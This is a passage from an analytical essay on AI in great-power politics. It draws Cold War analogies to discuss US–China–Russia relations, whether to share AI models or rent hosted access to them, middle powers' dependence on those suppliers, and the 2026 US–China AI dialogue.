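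But a nuclear power with little AI might not get much in return for its partnership. It could refuse the leader's demands, but it would have little AI to contribute to the other rival. It would have to offer something that AI couldn't replace, such as well-placed territory, as China did during the Cold War. The United States lost its listening posts near the Caspian Sea after the Iranian revolution of 1979. According to Dittmer, Deng Xiaoping, then China's leader, suggested monitoring Soviet missile tests from Chinese territory instead. The two countries later opened monitoring stations in Xinjiang, with American equipment and Chinese staff.

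China's control of rare earths, which many electronic products need, gives it similar bargaining power today. It restricted exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and CBS News reports that the two governments were still discussing the shortages at the September summit. A country could be well behind in AI and still be a valuable partner because of its minerals or location.

### Sharing AI with an ally

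A Cold War patron could punish an ally by cutting off aid. In July 1960 the Soviet Union recalled nearly 1,400 specialists from China, and Chinese engineers had to finish many projects without them. But Moscow could not take back everything it had given. Soviet engineers had largely equipped a uranium-enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which China completed and used to produce uranium for its 1964 bomb.

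Russia's recent help to China has the same drawback. Luchina writes that Russia helped China create a missile early-warning system, which might let China launch its own missiles before an attack arrived. If relations soured, Russia could end its support, but China would still know how the system works.

AI widens the difference between help that a provider can withdraw and help that it cannot.

| Form of help | What the provider can stop | What the recipient keeps |
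|---|---|---|
| Money and equipment | Future deliveries and spare parts | Whatever has arrived |
| Intelligence | Future reports | Old reports, which lose value |
| Specialists | Their work | The skills they taught |
| Access to a hosted model | All use, at once | Results it has already obtained |
| Copied model weights | Updates and technical support | A working model |

A US order in June 2026 cut British customers off from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, showing how quickly access to hosted models can disappear. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, responded by raising the question of technological sovereignty and pointing to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips (am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026)).

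Britain had not quarrelled with the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood the government to be worried about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could use those instead. An ally threatening to change sides could not count on such mild treatment.

A power that shares its model risks strengthening a coalition against itself. Using Caplow's numbers, suppose A, with a strength of 4, tries to keep C away from B by giving C a copy of its best model. The strengths of A, B and C become 4, 3 and 4. If C then joins B, A faces a coalition of 7 instead of 5. C could also pass the model on, which would make B as strong as A and bring the coalition to 8. In the Cold War, by contrast, China could not have brought the Soviet arsenal with it when it moved towards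 Washington.

If A offers only hosted access, it can cut C off, and C's strength returns to 2, or perhaps lower if C neglected its own AI industry in the meantime. This gives a leader good reason to rent out its AI, and an ally that wants to keep its freedom good reason to insist on a copy.

A copied model becomes less useful as it ages, though. A country whose own models are eight months behind would get about eight months' use from a copied frontier model before its own caught up. It could use that time to find a new supplier, while a country with only hosted access would not have that time. But China and the United States took much longer than eight months to come together after 1969.

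The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* describes a choice that middle powers already face: they can depend on the United States or China for access to AI models, or build their own. The first option is cheaper but exposes them to coercion. As an example, the essay says Washington has used its technological dominance to demand concessions from Britain on trade and regulation.

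The United States and China also compete for customers. In July 2025 Li Qiang, China's premier, offered to share Chinese AI, especially with poorer countries, days after the Trump administration announced a plan to export more American AI to allies (Mediafax's *China avertizează că inteligența artificială riscă să devină „jocul exclusiv*). Wang (2026), in *EU tech sovereignty may be ‘illusion’ as China, US dominate AI*, reports that a Chinese academic advised Beijing to make its products "indispensable" to middle powers.

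A customer can bargain with two rival suppliers as long as switching between them is easy, as it seems to be for ordinary software. In The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, the economist Alicia García Herrero writes that the American share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, fell from around 70% to about 30% in a year. Cheap Chinese models took much of the rest. OpenRouter's users are mostly developers looking for a good price, but a government that had built one country's model into its air defences would find switching far harder.

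### Who is the pivot today?

The pivot is always the power outside the worst of the three relationships. The United States cannot be the pivot today, because China and Russia get on better with each other than either does with Washington.

Luchina expects Russia and China to stay close. He says military cooperation, old grievances against American dominance and a settled border bind Moscow to Beijing, although neither wants a full alliance. He accepts that Russia may grow more cautious as China's arsenal expands, because Chinese missiles could reach Russia's main cities and bases. But he doubts Washington could again play one against the other while both are in conflict with the United States. As a scholar at a Russian state institute, he may understate the friction, though recent American diplomacy has not produced a visible split.

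The pivot is whichever of China and Russia gets on better with Washington. Trump met Xi Jinping three times between May and November 2026, and their talks in Shenzhen ran into lunch and kept Vladimir Putin waiting (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). On that evidence, US–Russian relations are the worst of the three relationships, and China is the pivot.

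American policy gives a different impression. Trump rejected new sanctions on Russia, and his officials have suggested reopening trade if the war in Ukraine ends, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). The US Commerce Department announced new restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). If technology matters more than ceremony, Russia might be the pivot.

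China is still better placed to play the other two powers against each other in AI, because the United States and Russia both want something from it. Russia is seeking AI partners in both countries. In May 2026 its first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, said that Russia and China had set up a working group and were helping to create an international AI organisation, but had not yet worked out any sums for joint projects (Vedomosti's *Мантуров: РФ ведет диалог с Китаем по теме искусственного интеллекта* (2026)). That autumn Putin's investment envoy, Kirill Dmitriev, said that Chinese "and even American colleagues" were interested in joint data centres (Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower*).

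Dmitriev's job is to attract investors, so his optimism is weak evidence. Any weaker country can benefit from good relations with two leaders, but it gains leverage only if it can withhold something both want. Russia's nuclear weapons, energy and role in ending the war in Ukraine fit that description better than its AI does.

### The US–China dialogue and its outsiders

When Washington and Beijing opened their AI dialogue in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls (Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026)). That November, both governments agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The new Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

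In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes similar statements from the two governments, except that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese government called them an "AI Dialogue". Trump said the same week that he was "not looking to open it up", since the United States was ahead.

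Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected the US and China to compare how they test advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After the November summit, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). China was vaguer in its account and mentioned only keeping AI under human control. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows.

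Even this modest arrangement worried people outside it. On the Russian state channel Vesti, the historian Andrei Sidorov regretted that Washington and Beijing had invited nobody else, and said Russia should take part. He was speaking for himself, and Russian officials may be less concerned. A Bloomberg column summarised in Adevărul's *Europa riscă să ajungă „aperitivul” din meniul lui Trump și Xi* warned that the European Union might end up applying rules on the pace of AI that Trump and Xi had set without it. It also quoted an economist who thought that calmer relations with Washington could leave Xi freer to pressure Europe. China had much the same worry about détente between Washington and Moscow in the 1970s.

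Other critics doubt that the great powers can agree on anything. After the three-power summit in Shenzhen, France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that the leaders disagreed about practically everything (Impacto Castex's *Xi, Trump y Putin celebraron una cumbre sobre desarme nuclear*), but he still objected to the EU's absence. The leaders' joint declaration, printed in Global Times' *Full text* (2026), covers nuclear risks, oil products, and reform of the United Nations and the International Criminal Court. It does not cover AI, so Russia is as much an outsider on that subject as Europe.

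Beijing has tried to calm such fears, as Kissinger did when he briefed the Chinese on his talks with Moscow. Its foreign ministry presents its AI dialogue with the United States as a route to AI that benefits everyone, and wants the United Nations to have a central role (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). In July 2026 Beijing also launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which gives other governments a forum where China is the leading power.

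When China feared a deal between the superpowers in the 1970s, it could move closer to one of them, and both had reason to care. Many of today's outsiders have less to bargain with. Data centres in South-East Asia, for example, have been useful both to American chip sellers and to Chinese developers who rent computing power. In a triangle like Kissinger's, the host countries might have won concessions from both sides in return for their cooperation. Instead, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the American rule of November 2026 requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and exempts companies headquartered in the United States.
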